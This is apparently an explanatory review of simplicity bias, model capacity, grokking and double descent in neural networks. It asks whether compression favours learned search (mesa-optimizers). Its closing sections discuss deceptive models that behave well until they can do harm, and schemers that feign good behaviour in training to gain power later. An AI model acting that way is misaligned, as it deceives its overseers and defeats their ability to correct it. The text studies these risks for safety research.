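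The third experiment shows that the bias of SGD doesn't always help. Each image contained a handwritten digit and a single pixel whose position also gave the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did, and its peak accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. This fits the theory, in which SGD learns the strongest component first, which isn't necessarily the one people want or the one with the shortest description.

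Earlier studies had found that SGD relied more on misleading cues than Adam or Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam and Muon relied on them more than SGD did when the pixel was faint enough, so the ranking of optimizers depends on the data. Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that Adam's adjustment of the step for each parameter partly undoes the architecture's advantage for simple functions, which might explain why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD. They did not test this. Mingard and colleagues had found only slight differences between Adam and three similar optimizers on MNIST.

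An optimizer's settings can matter as much as the choice of optimizer. *Watch Your Step* links Adam's bias toward large margins to the learning rate schedule, and *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) argues that the noise from small batches restores Muon's simplicity bias. Dragutinović and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the optimizers to differ. They could not run the corresponding comparison on large language models because nobody yet knows how to train those stably with plain SGD.

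## Limits on model capacity

Hubinger and his co-authors also named limited capacity as a source of simplicity. If a model can't hold a complicated function, training has to produce a simpler one. How often this happens depends on what "capacity" means, which could be the number of parameters, the set of functions a network can compute, or the number of bits that training can store in the network.

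A network's parameter count and the number of bits needed to pick out one of its functions can differ greatly. In the seven-bit network, making each first-layer unit use the same weight for every digit removes only about an eighth of the parameters, but it cuts the number of bits needed from 128 to eight.

Training can also fail to find a function that the network can compute. Paren's transformer, for example, was trained for too few steps to learn 18-digit parity. The number of bits a network stores in practice therefore depends on the optimizer, the penalties and the length of training, as well as the network's size.

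### Counting stored bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models can store by training them on data without patterns. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704, and a model can't use other sequences to predict it.

As in the two-part code, a sequence $x$ to which the model gives the probability $p(x)$ takes $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Any saving must come from information about the sequence in the parameters, so the number of stored bits is

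$$\sum_i \big(704 + \log_2 p(x_i)\big).$$

For example, if a trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, it has stored 604 bits about it.

The models were GPT-2-style transformers with up to eight layers and between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, each trained for a million steps. When the dataset was small, a model memorized all of it. With larger datasets, the number of stored bits levelled off, and Morris and his co-authors took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 sequences.

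Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 when trained with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits didn't store data. These values are lower bounds because gradient descent may not find the best way to use the parameters.

Other training setups give lower values. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed language model. A low reading can also mean that training was too short. For some of the other models, the reading was zero on the largest dataset. Training improved these models' predictions for random tokens in general, but 16,000 steps weren't enough to bring any training sequence below 704 bits.

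Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers. They trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which may explain much of why the figure is so low, but they did not measure how each affects storage. The relevant capacity for an experiment is the one measured under its own training conditions.

### When text exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. A model can save bits on real text by learning English, which isn't memorization in their sense. They therefore counted only the bits it saved on a training text beyond those that a reference model trained on much more text could save.

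As the dataset grew, the models first memorized more and then less. Their loss on new text rose as the dataset approached their capacity, and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this makes it generalize.

They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a text and checked whether the models continued it word for word. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training text, but those trained on very large datasets completed training texts hardly more often than texts outside the training set. Generalization can therefore explain the remaining successes.

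A larger dataset uses up more of the model's capacity, but it also contains more evidence about the patterns in the text, which would help a model of any size. Separating the two effects requires keeping the data fixed and changing the size of the model.

### The squeeze argument

Suppose a model has to give the right output for many inputs, but a table of these outputs takes more bits than the model can store. The model can memorize part of the table and guess the rest, or it can use a rule that takes fewer bits. If a rule that gives the right outputs fits into the model, it has a lower loss than any partial table. Training that finds the lowest loss must then find such a rule, even if neither the optimizer nor the architecture is biased toward simple functions.

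Modular division is a good test because its rule is short. Dividing $a$ by $b$ modulo 113 means finding the number that gives $a$ when multiplied by $b$, with multiplication wrapping around after 112. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 57, because $2 \times 57 = 114$, which wraps around to 1. There are 113 choices for $a$ and 112 for $b$, which can't be zero, so there are 12,656 pairs.

With half the pairs for training, the table has 6,328 answers. Song and Ye count $\log_2 115$ bits for each, because their vocabulary has 113 numbers and two symbols. The table then takes

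$$6{,}328 \times \log_2 115 \approx 43{,}300 \text{ bits},$$

which at 0.785 bits per parameter requires about 55,000 parameters. A model with room for 20,000 bits could store just under half of the answers. It would need 3.7 bits per answer on average to encode the whole table, while a model that had learned division would need almost none.

Training may still fail to find the rule. The rule also takes up parameters, and a model may be too small to hold either the rule or the table. Even if the rule fits, gradient descent may not reach it, and the model then does badly on the training set.

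*Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) describes a case where limited capacity seems to have pushed a model to learn a general rule instead of memorizing examples. Transformers were trained to add and subtract single digits, with 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5 left out of the training data. The smallest model, with about 1,460 parameters, solved these four problems in all 40 attempts. Models with 5,260 parameters or more solved none of them, although they answered every training problem correctly.

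However, even the smallest model seems large enough to store the table. The training set has 196 problems with at most 19 possible answers each, so the answers take no more than about 830 bits. At Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, the smallest model could hold about 1,150 bits. The experiment also tested only four problems. The smallest model got no addition right when at least one number had two digits, so it had learned something narrower than addition.

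Limited capacity also failed to produce a rule when Barron and White trained the models on the same arithmetic together with 50 facts about capital cities. The model with about 6,600 parameters forgot some of the facts and made mistakes on arithmetic it had previously memorized, so it didn't have enough capacity for both tasks. It still didn't solve any of the withheld problems.

### A race between memorizing and generalizing

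Song and Ye kept the data fixed and varied the size of the model. They trained transformers of many widths to divide modulo ten primes, from 97 to 139, with ten random starting points for each combination of width and prime. For several primes, including 113, the smallest models that learned both the training pairs and the unseen ones had slightly fewer parameters than the table would require. The squeeze argument predicts this, but the capacity estimate isn't exact enough for such a slight difference to confirm the argument.

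But models with plenty of room to store the table could also generalize without memorizing it first, which a hard limit on capacity can't explain. For division modulo 107, the table needs about 49,000 parameters. At about 137,000 parameters, nearly three times as many, at least one of the ten runs reached 98 percent accuracy on unseen pairs no later than it reached 99 percent on the training pairs.

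The explanation Song and Ye propose is that memorizing and generalizing are in a race. To time memorization by itself, they trained the same models on random data with as many bits as the table. The number of passes through the data, or epochs, depended mainly on the share $f$ of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}.$$

Memorizing takes about 37 epochs if the data fill a tenth of the model's capacity and about 3,100 if they fill half. For division modulo 113, these fractions correspond to models with about 552,000 and 110,000 parameters. The smaller model has twice the capacity needed to memorize the data, but by Song and Ye's fitted formula for generalization, it learns to divide in about 240 epochs, long before it could have memorized the division table.

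The formula describes data that fill between 2 and 51 percent of a model's capacity. The average time for half-full models is probably too low, because it leaves out runs that didn't finish within 5,000 epochs. Song and Ye suggest that memorizing slows down because examples share parameters, so storing one can disturb others. The slowdown is consistent with the finding in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) that larger language models need to see each training example fewer times to memorize 90 percent of the data.

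Training follows one of three patterns, depending on the model's size. The smallest models do badly on both the training pairs and the unseen ones. Somewhat larger models find the rule before they could memorize the training pairs, so accuracy on unseen pairs rises without a delay. Still larger models memorize faster than they find the rule, so they fit the training pairs first and generalize later, a delay called grokking. All the main runs used strong weight decay, which favours the rule once a network has memorized the training pairs.

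The model size at which the two measured times are equal was a good predictor of which primes needed larger models before grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across the ten primes. It was less accurate for the size itself, as grokking began at a size about 32 percent smaller than predicted. When Song and Ye varied the weight decay, they could locate both the predicted size and the size at which grokking began in only 19 of 42 cases, and the predicted size was typically 2.7 times too large.

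The measurements also make memorization look slower than it is. Song and Ye recorded training accuracy with dropout switched on, which causes extra mistakes. Memorizing random data therefore appeared to take 2 to 14 times as many epochs as it did when dropout was switched off for the measurement. The delays near the boundary are often only a few epochs, much shorter than in famous examples of grokking, so small changes in the thresholds could move the boundary.

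A new prediction would be a better test of the account. A larger prime makes the table bigger and slower to memorize, but it doesn't make the rule slower to learn in a model of the same size. If the prime is above some threshold, models of every size should therefore learn the rule before they memorize the table. Song and Ye estimate this threshold at about 168 from their fitted formulas.

In practice the change was more gradual. They found five cases beyond 168 in which all ten runs grokked, at primes between 173 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. At 197, grokking returned when they trained on 40 percent of the pairs or fewer, as expected if a smaller table is faster to memorize.

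If the race account is right, limited capacity favours simple functions well before the model has used all of its capacity. But this preference depends on training time. A model with enough capacity to store the table could still memorize it if no rule were available, so the effect is partly a bias of the optimizer.

### Putting a cap on complexity

Another approach is to limit complexity directly instead of making the network smaller. Mingard and colleagues did this for functions on seven bits by discarding every learned function whose Lempel-Ziv complexity was above a cap. They trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and compared three learners. One picked at random among all functions that fit the training set. The other two were the tanh networks described earlier, one with weight scale 1 and a strong simplicity bias, the other with weight scale 8 and a weaker bias.

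When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training set. They made the fewest errors when the cap equalled the target's complexity. Raising the cap further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the network with the strong bias.

A standard bound explains the random learner's errors. If a learner chooses from $N$ functions and fits $m$ examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its error is at most

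$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m} .$$

About $2^K$ functions have a complexity of up to $K$ bits, so the bound rises linearly with the cap $K$. With 100 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 24 percent for a cap of 30 bits and 45 percent for a cap of 60 bits.

The bound applies to the biased network too, but it assumes the worst case, in which the learner might return any function that fits the data. In 10,000 samples, the network at scale 1 never produced a solution with complexity much above 70 bits, so a cap above that level removed almost nothing it would have learned.

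Limiting capacity to remove complex functions matters most when the learner would otherwise pick them. A learner that already has a strong simplicity bias can have access to far more functions without picking the complex ones.

### Larger models with lower test error

As networks grow, they often generalize worse at first and then improve again, a pattern called double descent. The later improvement suggests that limited capacity is not the main reason networks generalize, because if it were, they should keep getting worse as they grow.

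*Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes experiments with ResNet18, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of which 15 percent had wrong labels. As the researchers made the layers wider, the test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit every training label.

A model at the interpolation threshold has very few ways to fit the training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) argues that test error falls again beyond the threshold because a larger class of functions contains more candidates that fit the data, some of which have a smaller norm and are smoother.

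A larger model can sometimes fit the same data with smaller weights. For example, suppose a linear model has one feature and one training example, for which the feature is 0.1 and the correct output is 1. The weight must then be 10. If we add a second feature whose value is 1 for this example, many pairs of weights give the correct output. The pair with the smallest norm is about 0.1 and 0.99, which reduces the squared norm from 100 to 0.99. Changing the original feature by 0.1 now changes the output by only about 0.01, instead of 1.

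Gradient descent finds this small-norm solution without a penalty if both weights start at zero. Starting the same model from large random weights could lead to a much worse solution. Extra parameters therefore help only in combination with something that determines which solution is found, such as the optimizer.

Wrong labels in the training data make the peak in test error higher. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, Hubinger explains that a network just large enough to fit its training data has to use whatever function fits the wrong labels, while a larger network can fit them in the simplest available way and still do well on new examples.

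### Hubinger's reading of double descent

Hubinger drew a stronger conclusion in a follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around*. Past the threshold, all models have zero training error, so a better fit to the training data can't explain why larger ones generalize better. The improvement must come from the inductive bias of the architecture and the optimizer. He argues that if this bias is roughly a simplicity bias, then among models with zero training error, larger ones are simpler than smaller ones.

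In the 2019 argument, limiting a model's size pushes training toward compressed policies. If size were the only source of that pressure, it would weaken as models grow. Hubinger's reading gives another reason to expect large models to learn compressed policies, though whether a compressed policy would be a mesa-optimizer is a separate question.

He expects larger models to have higher Kolmogorov complexity, because their weights contain a lot of noise, but lower "essential complexity" once one ignores the noise. He offers no way to measure essential complexity, so he infers simplicity from good generalization. That inference assumes that functions generalize because they are simple, which is part of what he needs to show.

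In the linear example above, the larger model has a smaller norm but not necessarily a shorter description, so whether it is simpler depends on the measure. One commenter on the post objected that people use "simple" for both smoothness and short description length, and that mesa-optimizers are supposed to be simple in the second sense. Evidence that larger networks learn smoother functions therefore wouldn't support the argument for mesa-optimizers unless smoother functions also tend to have shorter descriptions.

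Wilson cites two studies that provide some more direct evidence. In a 2020 study, larger models had fewer effective parameters after training, measured by the number of directions in parameter space along which the loss curves noticeably. In a 2024 study, larger language models generated sequences with lower estimated Kolmogorov complexity. He attributes this to the volume of flat, compressible solutions, which can occupy a larger share of parameter space as parameters are added.

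The evidence on volume from the previous sections is more mixed. Teney and colleagues found in their experiments that widening a random network did not make its functions simpler, and Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check fails in very wide versions of their matrix model. The effect of size probably depends on both training and volume.

Double descent also depends on how long training lasts. Another commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that it may disappear if one stops training when the error on held-out data stops improving, as people often do. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found something similar for a different kind of task in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*.

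Researchers trained language models of many sizes on facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations, and tested them on facts that follow from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. After long training, test loss first fell and then rose as model size increased, while training loss kept falling.

Wang and colleagues also compared each model at its best point during training. Larger models could match, but not beat, the smallest model that reached the best result. Extra parameters gave the models more room to overfit without leading them to a better rule. The curve is the reverse of what we would expect from Hubinger's reading, although double descent might still appear in larger models than they tested.

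*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) argues that grokking and double descent have the same cause. A network may quickly learn some patterns that generalize poorly and more slowly learn others that generalize well. If its inductive bias favours the slower ones, training longer or using a larger model can turn poor generalization into good. In Song and Ye's experiments, a larger model often memorizes before it generalizes, so the same model could seem complex or simple depending on when training stops.

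### How less room and more room can both help

A cap and extra size act on different ends of the range of functions. Let $H_1$ be the set of functions that a small model can compute, and let $H_2$ be the larger set for a bigger model that can also compute everything in $H_1$. For any fixed measure of complexity $C$,

$$\min_{\substack{f \in H_2 \\ f \text{ fits}}} C(f) \;\le\; \min_{\substack{f \in H_1 \\ f \text{ fits}}} C(f).$$

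A limit on model capacity helps by excluding complex functions that fit the data. Raising the limit lets more of these in, but it may also add a function that fits and is simpler than any available before.

Whether extra capacity helps or hurts depends on how the learner chooses among the functions that fit the data. The random learner of Mingard and colleagues usually returns a complex function because there are so many of them, so extra capacity hurts it and a cap helps. A learner that reliably returned the simplest function that fits would benefit from extra capacity or be unaffected by it. Real networks are somewhere between these two learners.

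Extra capacity lets a model compute a simpler function that fits the data when that function has a short description but needs many parameters. It doesn't help in this way if the smaller model can already compute the simplest function that fits. In the parity network described earlier, each extra digit requires another first-layer unit, even though the program for parity stays almost the same length. A network too narrow to compute parity might have to store a list of answers much longer than that program.

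The two effects also differ when some training labels are wrong. A model too small to memorize the wrong labels can't fit every training example, and may learn only the rule. A large model can fit every label, so at best it learns the rule plus a list of exceptions. The extra capacity then makes the learned function longer to describe, even if the model generalizes well.

### How full language models are

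Which effect matters for a language model depends on how its capacity compares with the amount of information in its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Even if a good model of the language needed only one bit to encode each token, the training text would contain 15 trillion bits, about 520 times the 2024 model's capacity.

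Such a model can't memorize most of its training text. Consistent with this, Morris and colleagues found that it became harder to tell from the loss whether a given text had been in the training set as the dataset grew relative to the model. Their fitted formula predicts that for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, this method does no better than chance on an average text. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

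For language models in initial training, the pressure from limited capacity therefore seems more relevant than double descent past the interpolation threshold. Hubinger limits his claim to models with zero training error, and says that below the threshold larger models can have more essential complexity than smaller ones. Developers often don't publish the size of their newest models or the amount of training data, so outsiders can't calculate how close those models are to their capacity.

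But a model with limited total capacity doesn't have to compress each thing it learns. The table for division modulo 113 takes 43,300 bits, which is one part in 665,000 of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. If questions about this kind of division came up often enough, storing the table could lower the loss more than any other use of those bits.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task changes the balance between capacity and data. Suppose the fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples whose answers contain 100 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with a million parameters could store all the answers twice over. The capacity limit then does not favor learning a rule over memorizing the answers, so any such preference must come from the speed of learning, the penalties, or the biases of the architecture and the optimizer.

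## The argument from compression to learned optimization

A preference for compressed policies makes mesa-optimizers more likely only if compressed policies tend to search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued from four premises that such policies do.

1. On some tasks, good performance requires a complex policy.
2. Training favours models with short descriptions.
3. A search procedure together with an objective is a short description of a complex policy.
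4. Gradient descent, which moves by small improvements, can reach a model that contains such a procedure.
5. Training on these tasks will therefore tend to produce mesa-optimizers.

Chess and Go fit the premises best. They have far too many positions to list, but a player can handle all of them with one strategy, looking ahead through possible moves and using rules of thumb to choose which ones to explore. Tic-tac-toe doesn't satisfy the first premise, because a few fixed rules are enough to play it perfectly, and random labels don't satisfy the third, because almost no list of them has a description much shorter than the list.

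The four premises don't quite establish the conclusion. According to the third, a search procedure is shorter than a list of answers. But training that favours short descriptions would select the procedure only if it were also shorter than the other policies that perform the task.

### Mazes with and without search

In one of their examples, a model receives a maze and must output a path from the start to the finish. Suppose that storing the turns for one maze takes 50 bits, and that a routine for finding a path through any maze takes 2,000 bits, including the objective of reaching the finish. These figures are invented. A table for $N$ mazes takes $50N$ bits, so the two are equally long at

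$$N = \frac{2{,}000}{50} = 40 .$$

With ten mazes, the table takes 500 bits and is the shorter policy. With 1,000 mazes, it takes 50,000 bits, 25 times as many as the search routine.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a single maze could be enough if it is long. At one bit per turn, a path with more than 2,000 turns takes more bits to store than the maze-solving routine. A training process that selected strongly for short programs might then produce a model that solves every maze, although it had seen only one.

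### Diverse tasks

Their other argument doesn't depend on simplicity bias. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can apply $P$ bits in total, and it has to prepare the model for $N$ tasks that each need a completely different policy. It can tune the model for each task in advance, or it can build a model that applies $x$ bits of its own when it meets a task. Building such a model costs $f(x)$ bits, and the rest is divided among the tasks. Training that makes the best use of its $P$ bits would choose the $x$ that maximizes

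$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } f(x) \le P .$$

The first term shrinks as tasks are added and the second doesn't, because the model can apply all of its own search to its current task. For example, let $f(x) = x^2$. The derivative is zero when $2x/N = 1$, so the best value is $x = N/2$. This holds until $x$ reaches $\sqrt{P}$, where $x^2$ uses up all of $P$. The table uses $P = 10{,}000$.

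| Tasks $N$ | Best $x$ | Advance tuning per task | Total bits per task | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing with two tasks, but with 1,000 it supplies all of the optimization, ten times as much as tuning alone could. The computing power available at runtime may limit $x$ further. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, whose simple responses come directly from evolution, with animals, whose brains can work out a response to a situation none of their ancestors met.

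They call this a toy model, and its result depends on $f$. With $f(x) = x^2$, the first few bits of search add almost nothing to the policy's complexity. If any search also required 2,500 bits of machinery that does nothing until it is complete, the best policy would include no search until there were more than 100 tasks.

The formula also assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. But a rule such as "prefer turns that lead toward the exit" helps in many mazes, so training has to learn it only once, and advance tuning then goes further than the formula predicts. The compression argument requires the tasks to share some structure, because one procedure has to solve them all. Mazes fit both assumptions fairly well because the paths differ but the same method finds them.

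### Which descriptions training keeps short

The second premise is true of some measures of simplicity and unproven for others, and the compression argument needs it to hold for program length. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, disputes this step. Program length doesn't account for running time, so by that measure one of the best ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it is in order. Programmers often accept slow code to keep it short, because their time costs more than the computer's.

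With gradient descent, by contrast, the network's size and number of layers are fixed in advance, and training looks for the parameters that perform best within those limits. Running a search takes up computation and memory that the network could have used for a better direct policy. The search's shorter description makes up for this only if training rewards shortness itself, and the post's author doubts that it does so strongly enough. He expects training to produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where there may be no shortcut and even a weak simplicity bias could be enough to favor search.

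One reply was that simple behaviours fill more of parameter space, so training tends to find them even though gradient descent does not search over descriptions. Evidence from random networks supports this for small networks and some measures of simplicity. The post's author answered that the effect can be negligible. For example, if a model is just a square matrix of numbers, the matrices that lose information have shorter descriptions than the rest, but a random matrix is almost never one of them.

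Ordinary networks also can't store a loop compactly. A search repeats the same few operations many times, and a program needs to state them only once. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out that a basic feed-forward network uses each weight once per run, so it needs a separate copy of the operations for every repetition. In the maze example, suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 bits describe the repeated part and that the search repeats it 30 times. The network then needs

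$$500 + 30 \times 1{,}500 = 45{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

and the break-even point moves from 40 mazes to 910. Training also has to learn each copy separately, since a change to the weights in one layer doesn't change those in the next. Transformers use the same weights at every position in a text, but they do so in parallel, so this gives them no way to feed the result of one step into the next within a layer. Recurrent networks do reuse their weights in sequence, and for them the original 2,000 bits may be about right.

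### Compressed policies that don't search

A policy can be short without comparing any candidates. To find the lowest point of the curve $ax^2 + bx + c$ with $a > 0$, one can try many values of $x$ and keep the best, or use the shorter method of computing $-b/2a$. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives the example of Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations directly. Transformers that grokked modular addition learned in training to compute the sum from angles, without testing possible answers. In any maze whose walls are all connected, keeping one hand on the wall leads to the exit, and this rule takes far fewer bits to state than a routine that compares paths.

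The objection is weaker if "search" is defined more broadly. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, uses the word for any process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing the options and scoring each one is an inefficient way to do this. People solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and directly evaluate few complete solutions. Wentworth thinks this general problem solving is what matters for mesa-optimization. His definition excludes methods that work for only a few kinds of problem, so a model that had learned only the formula for $-b/2a$ still wouldn't count as doing search.

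The wider definition makes it easier to believe that capable models will search, but it also makes the compression argument less specific. Compression favors a general problem solver only if the training tasks are varied enough to need one. For a narrower set of tasks, the shortest policy may be a formula or a few good rules. Mesa-optimizers and the policies found by training are both compressed, but that doesn't make them the same policies. The commenter who separated smoothness from description length compared this inference to concluding that cats are dogs because both are mammals.

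Some readers see a further problem in the finding by Teney and colleagues that each architecture has a characteristic complexity. If networks generalize well when this complexity matches the target's, training might favour policies about as complex as the task rather than the simplest ones that fit, and a search procedure would lose its advantage. Others reply that a network still needs only a bias toward simpler fits over more complex ones, and that a training set usually takes many more bits to describe than a search procedure does. These experiments give little support to either side, because their measures depend only on a network's outputs and so would score a search routine the same as a table that gives the same answers. At most, the measures could provide evidence against search based on its behaviour on inputs outside the training set.

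### Reaching a search procedure

Gradient descent can miss an excellent model if every small step toward it makes performance worse. Hubinger and colleagues call a model reachable if there is a path to it along which performance improves almost all the way. They consider the need for such a path a serious obstacle to learned search, because much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. For example, a component that generates possible paths through a maze is useless without one that scores them.

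But search can also develop from parts that are useful on their own. A game-playing network that estimates how promising a position is can choose moves from that estimate alone. Looking one move ahead improves its play, and looking two moves ahead may improve it further. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search could also arise from predicting human behaviour. People often choose by comparing options, so a model that predicts them well may have to represent this kind of reasoning, and could then reuse it for its own outputs. On either path, each stage improves performance before the full search exists.

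The maze example shows how search can benefit both when a model is large enough to hold the search routine and when it is small enough that it has to compress. With 1,000 mazes, a model that can store 1,000 bits has room for neither the search routine nor the full table. A model that can store between 2,000 and 50,000 bits can solve all the mazes by searching but not by memorizing. Above 50,000 bits it can do either, so a capacity limit no longer affects the choice. Capacity therefore favours search most in this middle range, which widens as the number of mazes grows.

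If the network has to store every repetition separately, the range disappears when there are fewer than 910 mazes, because the table is then shorter. Parameter counts can obscure this, since a recurrent network may have fewer parameters than a feed-forward one and still represent search more easily. Hubinger and colleagues say recurrent networks are likely to produce mesa-optimizers because these architectures give a model access to many kinds of computation.

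### Penalties on running time

A search routine does more work per run than stored rules do, so a penalty on running time favours working out good rules during training and storing them. In the maze example, suppose that the table needs 20 steps to produce a path, the search routine needs 5,000, and the penalty is one bit per step. The total penalty is then 7,000 bits for the search routine and $50N + 20$ bits for the table, so the number of mazes at which the two are equal rises from 40 to about 140.

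Designers can also reduce the benefit of learned search by building a search procedure into the system, as in chess and Go programs. The learned part then supplies only the judgements that guide the search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting each system to a narrow task as another way to make mesa-optimizers less likely.

Standard training has no explicit penalty on running time. The fixed number of layers rules out a search that needs more steps than the network can perform, but it does not penalize a search for using layers that would otherwise be unused. If a network has layers to spare, the only disadvantages of a short search are the parameters it needs and the competition for space inside the network.

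### Minimal circuits

Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that, among loop-free circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. Since these circuits can't loop, each step of a search needs its own gates, so a longer search needs a larger circuit. A lookup table for 20-bit inputs has about a million entries, and a circuit that tries a million candidates needs at least a million gates, so brute-force search has no clear advantage over memorizing.

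In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argues from two assumptions that small circuits aren't safe in general. He considers a large set of tasks of the form "classify this image according to these training examples". He assumes that the smallest circuit with a good average score works by training a model on the examples and then running that model. He also assumes that for at least one task, the resulting model is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well until it can do harm. He then combines the set into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. The score on this combined task equals the average over the set, so the same circuit is still the smallest that scores well, and it will sometimes run the deceptive model.

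Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't protect against unintended goals, because nothing makes that circuit apply the same standard to the models it trains. Searching for a simple model may be the fastest way to find a good one, but a simple model may be slow to run and have an unintended goal.

The argument doesn't disprove the original conjecture, because its first assumption already contradicts the conjecture. A circuit that trains models is searching through them, so if such a circuit is ever the smallest, the conjecture is false whether or not any model is deceptive. One commenter noted that the proof never uses the assumption about search and works equally well with any other property in place of "deceptive". The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some bad property on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit has it too.

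Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn anything, since it could have the right answers or good rules built in. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every added task, while a learning algorithm doesn't. He said, for example, that he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a table would eventually do worse but still expected direct rules to be faster than learning, and neither of them offered a proof.

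### Memory and written reasoning

A model that can save intermediate results and return to them isn't limited to the steps of a single run. Hubinger and colleagues expected such memory to favour mesa-optimizers, because it weakens the limit that a fixed number of layers puts on running time.

Writing out reasoning before an answer gives a language model a similar ability, because the same weights run again for each new word. In the maze example, a model that writes down every step of its search needs only one copy of the repeated part, which brings the description length back down from 45,500 bits to about 2,000. So the compression argument applies better to a model that reasons in writing than to the same model answering immediately. Such a search takes place partly in the text, where people can try to read it. Whether it counts as internal depends on where one draws the boundary of the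 model.

### Does compression favour unintended goals?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that compression also makes a mesa-optimizer more likely to have the wrong objective. If every door in the training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. There are many such alternatives to the intended objective, so at least one probably has a shorter description than the intended one. Their main comparison is with evolution. For people to care directly about spreading their genes, they would have needed inborn knowledge of DNA, whereas food and pain connect directly to the senses.

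A penalty on running time doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who cares about pain can skip that calculation. The penalty could therefore make the mesa-optimizers that do arise more likely to pursue a substitute for the intended objective, even if it makes mesa-optimizers rarer.

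In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined the worry that a bias toward simplicity could favor schemers, models that behave well in training because this helps them gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could give a schemer whichever of these goals is simplest, while a model that pursues the intended goal has to represent that particular goal. In a 2022 analysis by Hubinger, the two kinds of model have the same knowledge and search procedure and differ only in the length of the goal's description.

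Carlsmith estimated how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal. If a trillion-parameter model uses 1 percent of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving one out would save at most about a millionth of the model. But a schemer still needs the concept, because it has to understand what training rewards, so it can save parameters only in how it marks one of its existing concepts as its goal. With $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, an efficient label takes 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters compared with an average one, or one part in 20 billion of the model.

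Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training selects for simplicity. Carlsmith thinks the most plausible benefit of a simpler algorithm is that it frees parameters for other uses, and 50 extra parameters would hardly improve a model with a trillion. But if training picked models with a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the description length in bits, saving 50 bits would make the simpler goal about $10^{15}$ times as likely. As Carlsmith understands it, Hubinger's analysis assumes that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but Carlsmith doesn't take this for granted. Random seven-bit networks do show an exponential preference of roughly this form, but the preference is for whole functions, which is a very different case from the goals of a large model.

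Strong selection for simplicity would also have strange consequences. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on collecting gold coins should produce a model with that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. One could avoid them by assuming that concepts used often in training are easier to turn into goals, but this would also favour the intended goal. Scheming may also need extra parameters for deciding when to cooperate or defect, which could cancel a saving of 50 parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

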